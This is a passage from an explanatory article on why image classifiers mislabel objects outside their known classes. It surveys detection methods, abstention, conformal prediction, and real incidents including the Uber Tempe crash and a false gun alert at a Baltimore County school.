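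They tested six of these models on the ImageNet validation pictures, first with all 1,000 names and then with the correct name removed for each picture, so that every answer counted as an error. Judging by the precision figures, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct labels in the first test would also have accepted 53% to 69% of the answers in the second, even with the best score for each model. The rate was about 66% for SigLIP, the one model of the six that uses sigmoids instead of softmax. Separate outputs therefore gave no obvious advantage, although the models also differ in other ways.

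The test exaggerates the problem because many validation pictures show objects from more than one known class, so removing one name from the list often leaves another that is also correct. The test is also hard because ImageNet has many similar classes. For example, removing the correct dog breed leaves more than a hundred others.

Miller and colleagues then tried adding 2,500 nonsense words, such as "braxl", to the list. They counted a picture as unknown if its best match was one of these words.

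| Model | Accuracy, 1,000 names | Accuracy with nonsense words | Still given a listed name when the correct one was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 57% | 70% |
| SigLIP | 76% | 69% | 52% |
| ImageBind | 77% | 68% | 46% |
| LanguageBind | 79% | 69% | 42% |

The nonsense words caught as many as 58% of the pictures whose correct name was missing, but they lowered accuracy by five to nine points. For some models, they mainly caught errors that a confidence threshold would have rejected anyway.

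Listing every noun in the language is unlikely to be a better solution. When Miller and colleagues added more and more real words from WordNet to the list of labels, accuracy fell and the models became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A short list of likely alternatives may still be worthwhile, such as "pendant", "medal" and "brooch" for a photograph of jewellery.

On NINCO, CLIP did no better than an ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave CLIP the 1,000 ImageNet names and found false acceptance rates of 67% for a large version and 79% for a smaller one. The rate for ResNet-50 with its best score was 62%.

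### Answers in free text

Multimodal language models, such as GPT-4o, answer in text, so they can call the pendant "a silver pendant with a symbol I don't recognise", which no ImageNet-1K label could express. They still use softmax to choose each piece of a word, but the pieces can form any sentence, including a refusal to name the object.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compared five such models with ordinary classifiers. When the researchers listed all 1,000 ImageNet names in the prompt and asked for one, the models sometimes produced a name that wasn't on the list. The researchers replaced it with the listed name whose text vector was closest. For Qwen3-VL, the replacement was correct 39% of the time. A developer who does this to get tidy labels is again forcing every answer into a fixed set of classes, so a correct "pendant" could become "necklace".

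The free-text models seemed less tied to the mistakes in ImageNet's labels. On corrected labels, GPT-4o was right for 82% of all pictures and EVA-02, an ordinary classifier, for 90%. But on pictures of a single known class where the original label was wrong, GPT-4o was right for 38% and EVA-02 for 27%. The comparison can't show whether any model would decline to name an unfamiliar object, because the scoring counted every answer as correct on the 1,345 pictures without any listed class.

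Models that can answer in their own words can still report something familiar instead of what is in the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and all five answered every question about ordinary logos, animals, flags and game boards correctly. The researchers then asked the models to count stripes or legs in slightly altered images, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a puma with a fifth leg.

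The models' average accuracy was 17% across seven kinds of picture, including logos, animals, optical illusions and newly invented grid patterns. About 76% of their answers would have been correct for the standard version of the picture. Accuracy was 6% for altered logos and 2% for altered animals. When asked whether an altered picture showed the standard version, as in "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were right only 25% of the time.

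Counting may be part of the difficulty. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. But a simple classifier could predict the number of legs from the output of such models' vision component with 95% accuracy, so the output evidently contained this information and the models didn't use it. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38% and lowered the share of standard answers to 35%.

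Vo and colleagues tested altered versions of familiar things, not wholly unfamiliar ones. Their results suggest that the risk is greatest for an invented symbol that looks almost like a famous logo, since a model might name the logo and describe details that aren't in the picture. Their invented grids partly test how models handle unfamiliar patterns. One cell in each grid broke the pattern, and 43% of the models' answers about that cell matched what one would predict from the neighbouring cells. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar errors, but all these models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for models in late 2026.

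A model that can decline to answer may seldom do so. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on exam questions with pictures, including 253 that had no valid answer. With standard instructions, GPT-5 declined 5% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1%. With much stronger instructions to abstain, the figures rose to 37% and 42%. GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions then fell from 68% to 62%, and Claude's fell by one percentage point. Exam questions are only indirect evidence about photographs of unfamiliar objects, but the size of the change suggests that a user who wants "I don't know" as a possible answer should ask for it explicitly.

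## Can a classifier that has seen only its own classes recognise what is new?

Outlier exposure and extra "unknown" classes both need pictures from outside the known classes. Without them, a detector can use only what the network learned from the known classes, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is often too little. In one of their examples, a network learns only to tell cars from trucks, so it doesn't need to learn features that separate trucks from dogs. If a dog produces the same features as a truck, no score computed from those features can distinguish the two.

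They also argue that the usual scores don't measure what a user wants to know, which is how likely it is that the picture shows none of the known classes. Confidence depends on how clearly one known class outscores the others, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. For example, a photograph of two known objects often gets low confidence because two labels are correct. When Li and colleagues tested how well scores based on the logits separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%.

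They also trained small networks on only two or three classes, where the problem was most severe. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks labelled 95% of test pictures of those classes correctly. But the Mahalanobis distance separated these classes from dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the feature vectors of dogs lay almost entirely among those of cats. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks.

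These cases are extreme because a network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning much about cats, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to tell 120 dog breeds apart. The 53.7% also comes from only one detector, and another might find some difference between cats and dogs in the same vectors.

### What the proofs rule out

Fang, Li and colleagues were among the first to study mathematically whether any method could learn to detect new objects from known classes alone, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some method's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as the number of training examples grows. The same method must achieve this for every combination of known and new pictures that the problem allows.

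In general, detection is not learnable in this sense if the same picture could show either a known or a new object. For example, a tightly cropped photograph could show either a bolo tie (a known class) or a pendant (a new one). Whether a detector should accept it depends on how often users photograph pendants, which can't be learned from pictures of known classes.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when no picture is ambiguous. Fang and colleagues prove that ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because the number of possible 224-by-224 colour pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

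Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result with a simpler problem. The correct rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and a program that sees only accepted numbers has to find the exception. Infinitely many candidates remain no matter how many examples it sees. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever one of the candidate rules is perfect and the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary learning. They also showed that if half of all test pictures are new, every method has an error rate of at least 25% in some cases.

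Detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions, for example that every new image is farther than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any image within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts a new image, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

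Garov and Chaudhuri prove that near pictures can be learnable too, if either the known or the new pictures become gradually rarer towards the boundary between them.

None of this guarantees that ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs are enough. Splitting the range of each feature into two halves gives about 1,000 combinations for ten features, but more than 10³⁰ for 100 features. Real photographs probably occupy only a small part of this space, which would make the task easier. However, a feature-based detector can use a difference between familiar and new photographs only if the network's features preserve it. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features evidently didn't separate most dogs from cats.

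### Naming can take fewer examples than detecting

Yang and colleagues measured how often networks give an unknown object the nearest label. They also proved that finding the nearest class can take far fewer training examples than detecting that an object is new. Their simplest case uses points on a number line. One class has common examples between 1 and 2 and rare ones between 3 and 4. The other class mirrors it on the negative side. The new examples lie between 5 and 6 and between −6 and −5.

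A program needs only to have seen common examples on both sides to give a new example the label of its nearest class. It can then put the boundary between them, near zero. With 32 training examples, the chance of having seen both is more than 99%.

To classify 5.5 as new but 3.5 as familiar, the program must also have been trained on the rare examples. If one training example in 10,000 is rare, the program needs about 60,000 examples for a 90% chance of getting rare ones on both sides. If there are C classes and a fraction ε of the examples is rare, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to C log C for naming the class and at least C/ε for detecting what is new.

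The theorem sets a stricter standard than the usual tests, which let a detector reject one known picture in 20. A program that rejected everything beyond the common examples would catch every new one and wrongly reject only one known example in 10,000. The difficulty therefore lies mainly in unusual views of known objects, perhaps a bolo tie photographed from behind. The theorem also proves only that such cases exist, and it concerns what a program could learn rather than what an ordinary network does.

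### How much do the features reveal?

Li and colleagues tested how much information about new objects an ImageNet network's features contain. They took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) and trained a separate linear classifier on feature vectors from both known and out-of-set pictures. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on examples of the new objects, which a real detector lacks. They then tested it on other pictures from the same collections.

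They use the oracle to split the Mahalanobis detector's error, the amount by which its AUROC falls short of 100%, into parts. They attribute the oracle's own error to indistinguishable features. Another part comes from irrelevant features, which add to the distance without helping to separate known from new. To measure this part, they kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions along which the known and out-of-set vectors varied most, choosing the number that worked best.

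Suppose the AUROC were 75% with all the features, 87% with the selected directions and 93% for the oracle. Of the 25 points of error, 12 would come from irrelevant features, 7 from indistinguishable ones and the other 6 from other causes.

In the real tests, keeping only the best directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the two transformers, this closed nearly all the gap between the detector and the oracle. But even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate known pictures from those in the more difficult collections.

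The best directions depended on the collection of pictures. When Li and colleagues chose 32 directions for ViT-S/16 using pictures from ImageNet-OOD, the detector became better at rejecting ImageNet-OOD pictures but worse at rejecting those from Textures and iNaturalist.

They illustrate this with examples that are single numbers. Suppose known examples follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that treats numbers far from 0 in either direction as new has an AUROC of 86%, and one that treats only large numbers as new has 92%. If the new examples lie around −2 instead, the first detector still has 86%, but the second drops to 8%. The first is therefore the safer choice when there are no examples of what is new, although a detector that checks only the correct side would always do better.

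Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, but the experiment cannot establish this. A linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining pictures. Earlier layers of the network may also contain information that is missing from its final feature vector.

### Learning the collection instead of the novelty

A developer could try to find the right directions by fitting a detector to several collections of out-of-set pictures. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested how well such detectors work on a collection they were not fitted to. They used 11 ImageNet networks and five collections: NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

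First, they fitted a detector to half of a collection and tested it on the other half. Then they fitted it to the other four collections and tested it on the same pictures. They repeated the experiment with six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100, using six collections. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
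|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| Small neural network on all features | 99.1% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

VarRatio, the score in the first row, uses only pictures of known classes. It treats a picture as new if the picture is far from the nearest class average and its distances to the class averages vary little. On ImageNet, the linear fit to all features improved on this score by 9.8 points when it had seen the collection, but by 2.5 points when it hadn't. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted score on a new collection.

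Lee and Kang conclude that the fitted models had mostly learned to recognise one particular collection of images. Testing them on the other half of that collection can't reveal this, because whatever identifies the first half also identifies the second.

The explanation is geometric. A linear fit learns the direction from the average feature vector of the known pictures to that of the out-of-set pictures. If a new collection lies in a somewhat different direction, the fit separates it less well. The loss of separation is

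L × (1 − cos θ)

L is the distance from the average known picture to the average picture in the new collection, measured relative to the normal spread of the features. θ is the angle between the direction from the first average to the second and the average direction of the other collections.

With all the features, L averaged 3.55 and cos θ averaged 0.49. The separation is therefore about 3.55 for a collection the detector has seen and 3.55 × 0.49 = 1.74 for a new one. If the scores follow bell curves, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 99% and 89%, fairly close to the measured 98.9% and 91.7%. Across 274 combinations of networks and inputs, the predicted and measured losses correlated at about 0.97.

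The collections lie in different directions partly because their pictures resemble different known classes. A collection of plants, for instance, might lie mostly near the few plant classes in ImageNet-1K. A detector can learn to reject pictures near those classes, but that won't help it reject photographs of furniture.

To test this explanation, Lee and Kang fitted detectors to each picture's distances from the 1,000 class averages. One version kept the distances in class order, and the other sorted them from smallest to largest, which hides which class is nearest. The AUROC was 8.3 points lower on new collections than on familiar ones when the distances were in class order, but only 3.1 points lower when they were sorted. Ordinary overfitting explains much less of this drop. When Lee and Kang gave a neural network the same 13 summary measures and increased its size from 13 to 540,000 parameters,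 its AUROC on new collections changed by only 0.3 points.

The loss shrank as Lee and Kang added more collections to the fit, and it was still shrinking when they had no more to add. A much more varied set of out-of-set pictures might therefore help more. Adjusting a single constant on a separate validation collection also did no harm, since the AUROC was 89.4% whether or not the test included a new source of pictures.

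These results support Li and colleagues' point about irrelevant features more than their point about indistinguishable ones. With examples from the right collection, a simple linear fit separated known from out-of-set pictures almost perfectly, so the features contained most of the information needed to tell them apart. Replacing the linear fit with a neural network added only 0.2 points, which suggests that a flat boundary was nearly sufficient there. But some of the separation may have come from differences in the source or style of the photographs rather than from the objects in them.

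ImageNet-OOD removes many of those differences. Li and colleagues' oracle still had an error of more than five points on it with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data. So some new objects seem hard to separate in the features, but a detector without examples makes more errors because it has no way to determine which features to use.

### Remedies that leave the question unchanged

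Li and colleagues also tested several ways to improve the network itself. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure made it better at rejecting most collections of new objects, though not MNIST digits. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes that came from other sources or had added noise and blur. The training had made it less confident about unfamiliar-looking pictures, including some that it should have labelled.

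In another test, a ResNet-18 was trained with two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an "unseen" class containing cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Because the unseen class contained only two kinds of object, the test shows how the remedy fails but not how often it would fail with a larger and more varied class.

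Another approach is to compare many networks that fit the training data about equally well, on the theory that they will disagree about unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as training pictures are added, even though unfamiliar objects remain just as common. In a small test with three known classes, an approximate version of this method got worse at detecting unfamiliar objects as they added training data, and performed more like a single network.

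The false acceptance rate falls slowly as networks get larger. On ImageNet-OOD, it was 77% for ResNet-50 and 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2 with plain confidence, and 80% and 45% with the maximum logit. The best of six common scores did worse than the oracle for the larger network too.

### How much does the limit matter with many classes?

If two pictures produce the same feature vector, no detector that uses only that vector can tell them apart. But it is open to dispute how often a new object produces the same vector as a familiar one in a network with many known classes.

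Training on more classes encourages a network to learn more varied features, some of which will also describe objects outside those classes. Dietterich and Guyer's test with extra training classes supports this, and Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes helps. Across 54 networks, they found that detection performance closely tracked ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more.

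They are more cautious about the strongest results, because several of the best networks had trained on ImageNet-21k before they learned the usual 1,000 classes, and the pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from that larger collection. These networks may recognise the "new" objects because they were already trained on labels for them. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on NINCO, described earlier, suggest that the advantage comes instead from better features in general. Both explanations may be partly right, as the two teams used different pictures.

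Some of Li and colleagues' evidence for overconfidence about new objects also has a simpler explanation. They report that logit-based scores do no better than chance at separating the "striped" pictures in Textures from known classes. But many of those pictures show zebras, which are a known class, so the network's confidence may be justified.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a similar fault in another benchmark, which counted a class from the training data as new. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, which shows that a detector can appear to fail because of a mistake in the test. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and agrees that detectors without examples of new objects fall short of an oracle.

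Detectors also work much better on many far pictures, such as the iNaturalist plants, than one might expect from the worst-case proofs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real collections may have helpful properties that the worst cases lack, such as a gap between known and new pictures. They leave open whether such properties explain why particular detectors succeed.

The pendant is harder to recognise as new because there may be no such gap between it and bolo ties. An ImageNet network has to separate bolo ties from necklaces and chains, so its features probably record something about cords and clasps. Training an oracle on photographs of pendants and bolo ties would show whether those features are enough to tell the two apart, but a detector trained without pendants would still have to find the right features.

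## How far can a user rely on the label?

A ResNet-50 that labels 80% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly will usually do worse in use, because every validation picture shows one of the known classes and a user's pictures may not. The user needs to know what share of the labels is correct on their own pictures. That share depends on the pictures as well as on the network.

### Counting the right labels

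Suppose a classifier with a detector receives 1,000 pictures, 200 of them out-of-set. The detector accepts 95% of the 800 known-class pictures, which is 760, and the network labels 80% of those correctly, which is 608. If the detector also accepts half of the out-of-set pictures, the user sees another 100 labels, all wrong. So 608 of the 860 labels are right, or 71%. In general, the share of accepted labels that are right is

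(1 − u)·a·c / [(1 − u)·a + u·f]

Here u is the share of out-of-set pictures, a is the share of known-class pictures that the detector accepts, f is the false acceptance rate, and c is the accuracy on the accepted known-class pictures. Raising u from a fifth to a half lowers the result from 71% to 52% with the same network and detector. Without a detector, a and f are both 1 and the formula simplifies to (1 − u)·c, which gives 64% when u is a fifth and 40% when u is a half.

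The table shows the same calculation with false acceptance rates measured on ImageNet networks (see the section on detectors). It uses c = 80% for ResNet-50 and c = 90% for the transformer EVA02-L. These are rough accuracies on all known-class pictures, so accuracy on the accepted ones may be slightly higher.

| Network and kind of out-of-set picture | False acceptance | 1% out-of-set | 20% | 50% | 90% |
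|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with plain confidence, NINCO | 72.4% | 79% | 67% | 45% | 10% |
| EVA02-L, close lookalikes | 65.0% | 89% | 77% | 53% | 13% |
| EVA02-L, NINCO | 16.9% | 90% | 86% | 76% | 35% |
| EVA02-L, iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 81% |

The detector hardly matters when only 1% of the pictures are out-of-set, because almost all the wrong labels are then ordinary mistakes on known classes. When 90% are out-of-set, the result depends almost entirely on the detector and on how closely the strange objects resemble known ones. No detector can raise the result above c unless it also rejects some of the network's ordinary mistakes.

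Few users know u, but they can directly measure the share of accepted pictures that are labeled correctly. If someone checks 200 randomly chosen accepted pictures by hand and finds 142 correct labels, the estimated share is 71%, give or take about six points. The estimate holds only while the same kinds of pictures keep arriving.

### Penguins in the Amazon

A classifier's average accuracy over all labels can be high even when one label is nearly always wrong. Warden gives the example of an animal classifier with a penguin class, used in the Amazon jungle, where presumably every "penguin" label is a mistake. Pendants could cause the same problem in a jeweller's catalogue. Suppose the catalogue has five bolo ties and 50 pendants, and the network labels four of the bolo ties and 15 of the pendants "bolo tie". Only four of those 19 labels are right, however well the network labels the rest of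 the catalogue.

Warden points out that the percentages depend on each class being as common in use as it was in training. He suggests finding out how common the classes really are and adjusting the output to match. One way is to multiply each class's probability by its real frequency, divide by its frequency in training, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The ImageNet-1K classes are about equally common in training. If necklaces and chains were each 20 times as common in the catalogue as every other class, the invented pendant's 76% for bolo tie would become 21%, and its 10% for necklace would become 56%. Necklace is a more sensible guess, but it is still wrong, and no adjustment of this kind can produce the right label because the classifier has no percentage for pendants.

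Warden mainly advises keeping unsuitable pictures away from the classifier. An app can tell people to fill the frame with a leaf before the classifier runs, much as banking apps guide people who photograph a cheque. A developer can also add a simple classifier that runs first, trained to tell leaves from a random selection of other photographs. If it finds no plant, the app shows an error message instead of running the disease classifier.

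The formula shows why this advice is good. In the example with 50% out-of-set pictures, cutting their share to 5% would raise the proportion of correct labels from 52% to 78%. A better detector would have to cut false acceptance from 50% to under 3% to achieve the same improvement. A gate that checks for leaves can easily reject keyboards, but it will let through a leaf from a crop that the app doesn't cover.

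### Judging both kinds of error together

Wrong labels come from unknown objects and from mistakes on known ones, and researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose scoring them together. Their program computes two scores for each picture, one estimating whether it shows a known class and the other whether the label is right. The program shows the label only if both scores pass their thresholds.

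They measure the result by precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted labels that are right, the same quantity as in the formula above. Recall is the share of all known-class pictures that the program both accepts and labels correctly, or a·c. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example with 200 out-of-set pictures, precision is 71% and recall is 608/800 = 76%, so F1 is 73%. A program that accepted only its ten safest pictures could have perfect precision, but its recall and F1 would be close to zero. The paper's main measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach. A second measure takes the lowest share of wrong labels at each level of coverage (the share of known-class pictures accepted) and averages these shares over all levels.

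The second score helped only a little. With DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, confidence alone reached an F1 of 70.6% when the out-of-set pictures were near and 79.1% when they were far, while the best pair of scores reached 70.7% and 79.6%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered the companion measure, the average share of wrong labels, from 24.1% to 22.6% for near pictures and from 9.8% to 7.7% for far ones. With a larger DINOv3 network, the best pair raised F1 by up to 1.4 points. A revised training recipe, SURE+, raised it slightly more with confidence alone.

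When thresholds are chosen and tested on the same images, the best pair also can't do worse than either score alone, because a developer can always set one threshold so low that it rejects nothing. Li, Sha and colleagues ran a fairer experiment with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, combining confidence with ReAct, a detector score that caps unusually large features. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 pictures as the unfamiliar images, then tested with MNIST digits. The pair reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% and 24.9% for the single scores.

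The same experiment shows that a threshold chosen on one set of images can work badly on another. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9%. The best confidence threshold was 93% with CIFAR-10 but 37% with the digits. A threshold copied from a published test may therefore be far from the best one for a user's own pictures.

F1 depends on the mix of pictures in the test, because precision does. On CIFAR-100, confidence separated near and far pictures from known ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 80.8% and 79.3%. Yet F1 was 67% for near and 57% for far, most likely because the far test contained more out-of-set pictures. F1 also depends on the score used to judge whether a label is right. When the paper used ViM instead of confidence, F1 on the near test fell from 67% to 47%.

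### Leaving the hard pictures to a person

A program abstains when it withholds a label, and someone then has to deal with the picture. In the example of 1,000 pictures, the detector rejects 140, of which 100 are out-of-set and 40 show known classes. Even if a person names all 140 correctly, 252 of the accepted pictures still have wrong labels, and the person never sees those pictures.

The reviewer's work also depends on the proportion of out-of-set pictures. If only ten of the 1,000 pictures are out-of-set, the detector rejects about 55, and about 50 of those show known objects. A reviewer who finds nothing unusual in nine out of ten rejected pictures may well stop looking closely.

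With two scores, the program can treat rejected pictures differently depending on why they were rejected. If a picture seems to show no known class, it is better to ask the reviewer for a free-text description than to list the five most likely labels, which would mislead them. If the picture seems familiar but two labels are almost equally likely, the list is useful.

The case for letting a classifier withhold a label from an unfamiliar image is strong in medicine. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that sorts lung cancers into two common types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Without a safeguard, the program would label a slide of a rare tumour as one of these two types.

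One detector for pathology slides needs no further training. For each diagnosis, it averages a vector computed from the disease's name with one computed from a single example slide. It then compares a new slide with these averages and rejects the slide if even the best match is poor. In tests on more than 14,700 slides from five sources, it did better than 40 other detectors. Slides pose difficulties like those of photographs, since similar tumours can arise in different organs, and stains and scanners change a slide's appearance without changing the diagnosis. The usual threshold accepts 95% of known cases, so a pathologist would also have to review one in 20 of the slides that the program could have handled. The tests used stored slides and didn't measure outcomes for patients.

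### Falling back to "dog"

A program can give a more general answer instead of abstaining when no single label is probable enough. For a dog, it can add up the probabilities of the 120 breeds in ImageNet-1K. If a picture gets 30% for beagle, 25% for basset and 35% spread over other breeds, the program can answer "dog" with a probability of 90%. It can keep moving up the WordNet hierarchy until the total passes a chosen threshold.

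This works well for one common kind of near out-of-set picture, a dog whose breed is missing from the list, because the label "dog" is still correct. It works less well for the pendant, because WordNet puts ties under clothing and necklaces under jewellery, and the narrowest term that covers both is probably about as informative as "man-made object". A developer could instead define a group for things worn around the neck. In the invented example, bolo tie, necklace and chain had a combined 90.5%, and the group's label would be correct.

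Falling back to a broader label can't correct one that has nothing to do with the object. A bird feeder labelled "hummingbird" becomes "bird", and the star's surface labelled "jellyfish" becomes "animal". At the top of the hierarchy, the total is always 100%, and the label is always true but gives the user no information.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of labels with a mathematical guarantee, for example that the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. It works with any trained classifier. The developer takes some labelled pictures that the network was not trained on, say 999, and computes for each one

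s = 1 − (probability of the correct label)

The developer sorts these values and takes the 900th smallest, q. For a new picture, the program returns every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.95, the program returns every class with a probability of 5% or more. For the pendant, it would return "bolo tie" and "necklace" but not "chain", which has a probability of 3.8%.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its value of s is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It is therefore among the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets.

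But the argument only works if the new picture's correct label is on the list. The pendant has no such label, so s is undefined for it, and no set of ImageNet-1K labels can contain the right answer. The success rate on out-of-set pictures is therefore zero, whatever rate the developer chose. If a fifth of a user's pictures are out-of-set, a method that succeeds on 90% of known-class pictures succeeds on 72% of the whole collection.

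The size of the set isn't a reliable warning either. An unfamiliar picture may produce a large set, an empty one, or a single confident label, as the star's surface would. A developer can apply the same ranking argument to a detector's score and guarantee that it rejects at most 5% of known-class pictures. That guarantee covers *a* in the formula, but the user's problem comes from *f*, and pictures of known classes can't guarantee anything about *f*. Adding out-of-set pictures to the 999 would help only with unfamiliar pictures from the same source.

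### The pedestrian in Tempe

The best-documented failures involve larger systems than an ImageNet classifier, with several sensors and programs and people in charge. They are useful here because investigators traced what happened to a label after the software produced it.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the labels the car's system gave her. The system based most of them on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

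| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

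The system had a "pedestrian" class, so she was not an out-of-set object in the strict sense. But it never used that class for her, because the software didn't recognise a person walking beside a bicycle, away from any crossing, as a pedestrian.

The changing labels did so much damage because the next program discarded the object's earlier positions each time the label changed, and started again as though the object had just appeared. It therefore could not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. The system had 5.6 seconds' warning, although by a rough calculation from its braking limits it needed only about two to stop in time.

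The case also shows that a label for "none of these" is safe only if the software responds to it safely. This system had such a label, called "other". The software treated objects with that label as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Other decisions by Uber had nothing to do with labels. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking, because the developers feared false alarms. It gave the operator no warning during that second. It was also not designed to brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. The operator, whose job was to step in, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely monitored the remaining one. After the crash, it put a second operator back and changed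 the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn detained a group of students outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software, which searches images from school cameras for guns, had flagged one of the students, who had been eating crisps.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* (2026) describes the incident as software mistaking a bag of crisps for a firearm. The state's inspector general for education, quoted by the local news site The Banner, gave a more exact account, in which the alert was based on the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. A company spokesperson said the way light fell on the bag was also to blame.

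A gun detector can answer "no gun", so it didn't make this error for lack of a suitable label. The rarity of guns matters more. In *What is Omnilalert?*, Matthews (2026) reports that, according to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. He also cites the inspector general's findings that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. Some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or things that deserved a second look, so they weren't all mistakes. Even so, the 90% given for one alert is a poor guide to how often such alerts lead to a real gun.

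The number of pictures checked explains most of this. The Banner reports 9,500 cameras. If the software checked one picture per second from each, it would check about 820 million a day. Even if it wrongly flagged only one picture in every 100 million, the schools would get about eight false flags a day. Nearly all flags would be false because almost no picture shows a gun.

In this case people caught the error, but the police came anyway. Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and passed it on at 7:04 p.m. School safety staff looked at the pictures, saw no threat and cancelled the alert by 7:06. The school's principal, one of fifteen people who had received the alert, did not notice the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to a police officer assigned to the school, and officers arrived at 7:23. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the picture on a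 phone could miss the cancellation message.

The student's family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't take race into account. That doesn't rule out bias, because a network can respond to anything visible in its training pictures. Comparing false alarm rates between groups of students would be a better test.

Four students sued on 17 November 2026. They want a court to bar the county from using the software until the county has proper procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing them. The software's maker, Omnilert, has maintained that the system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review.

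The company also faces a lawsuit over the opposite error. Matthews reports that a student injured in a shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 sued in May 2026, alleging that the software was running and missed the gun. The student also alleges that the company didn't properly disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on either complaint. Changing the threshold would not fix both errors, since a stricter one would reduce false alarms but miss more guns.

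### Sorting, searching and acting

Whether a label is good enough depends on what a mistake costs and on whether anyone will notice it.

An ImageNet label is usually good enough as a suggestion for sorting personal photographs. Many of the pictures will be out-of-set, since people often photograph one another, but a photograph in the wrong folder wastes only a few seconds of its owner's time.

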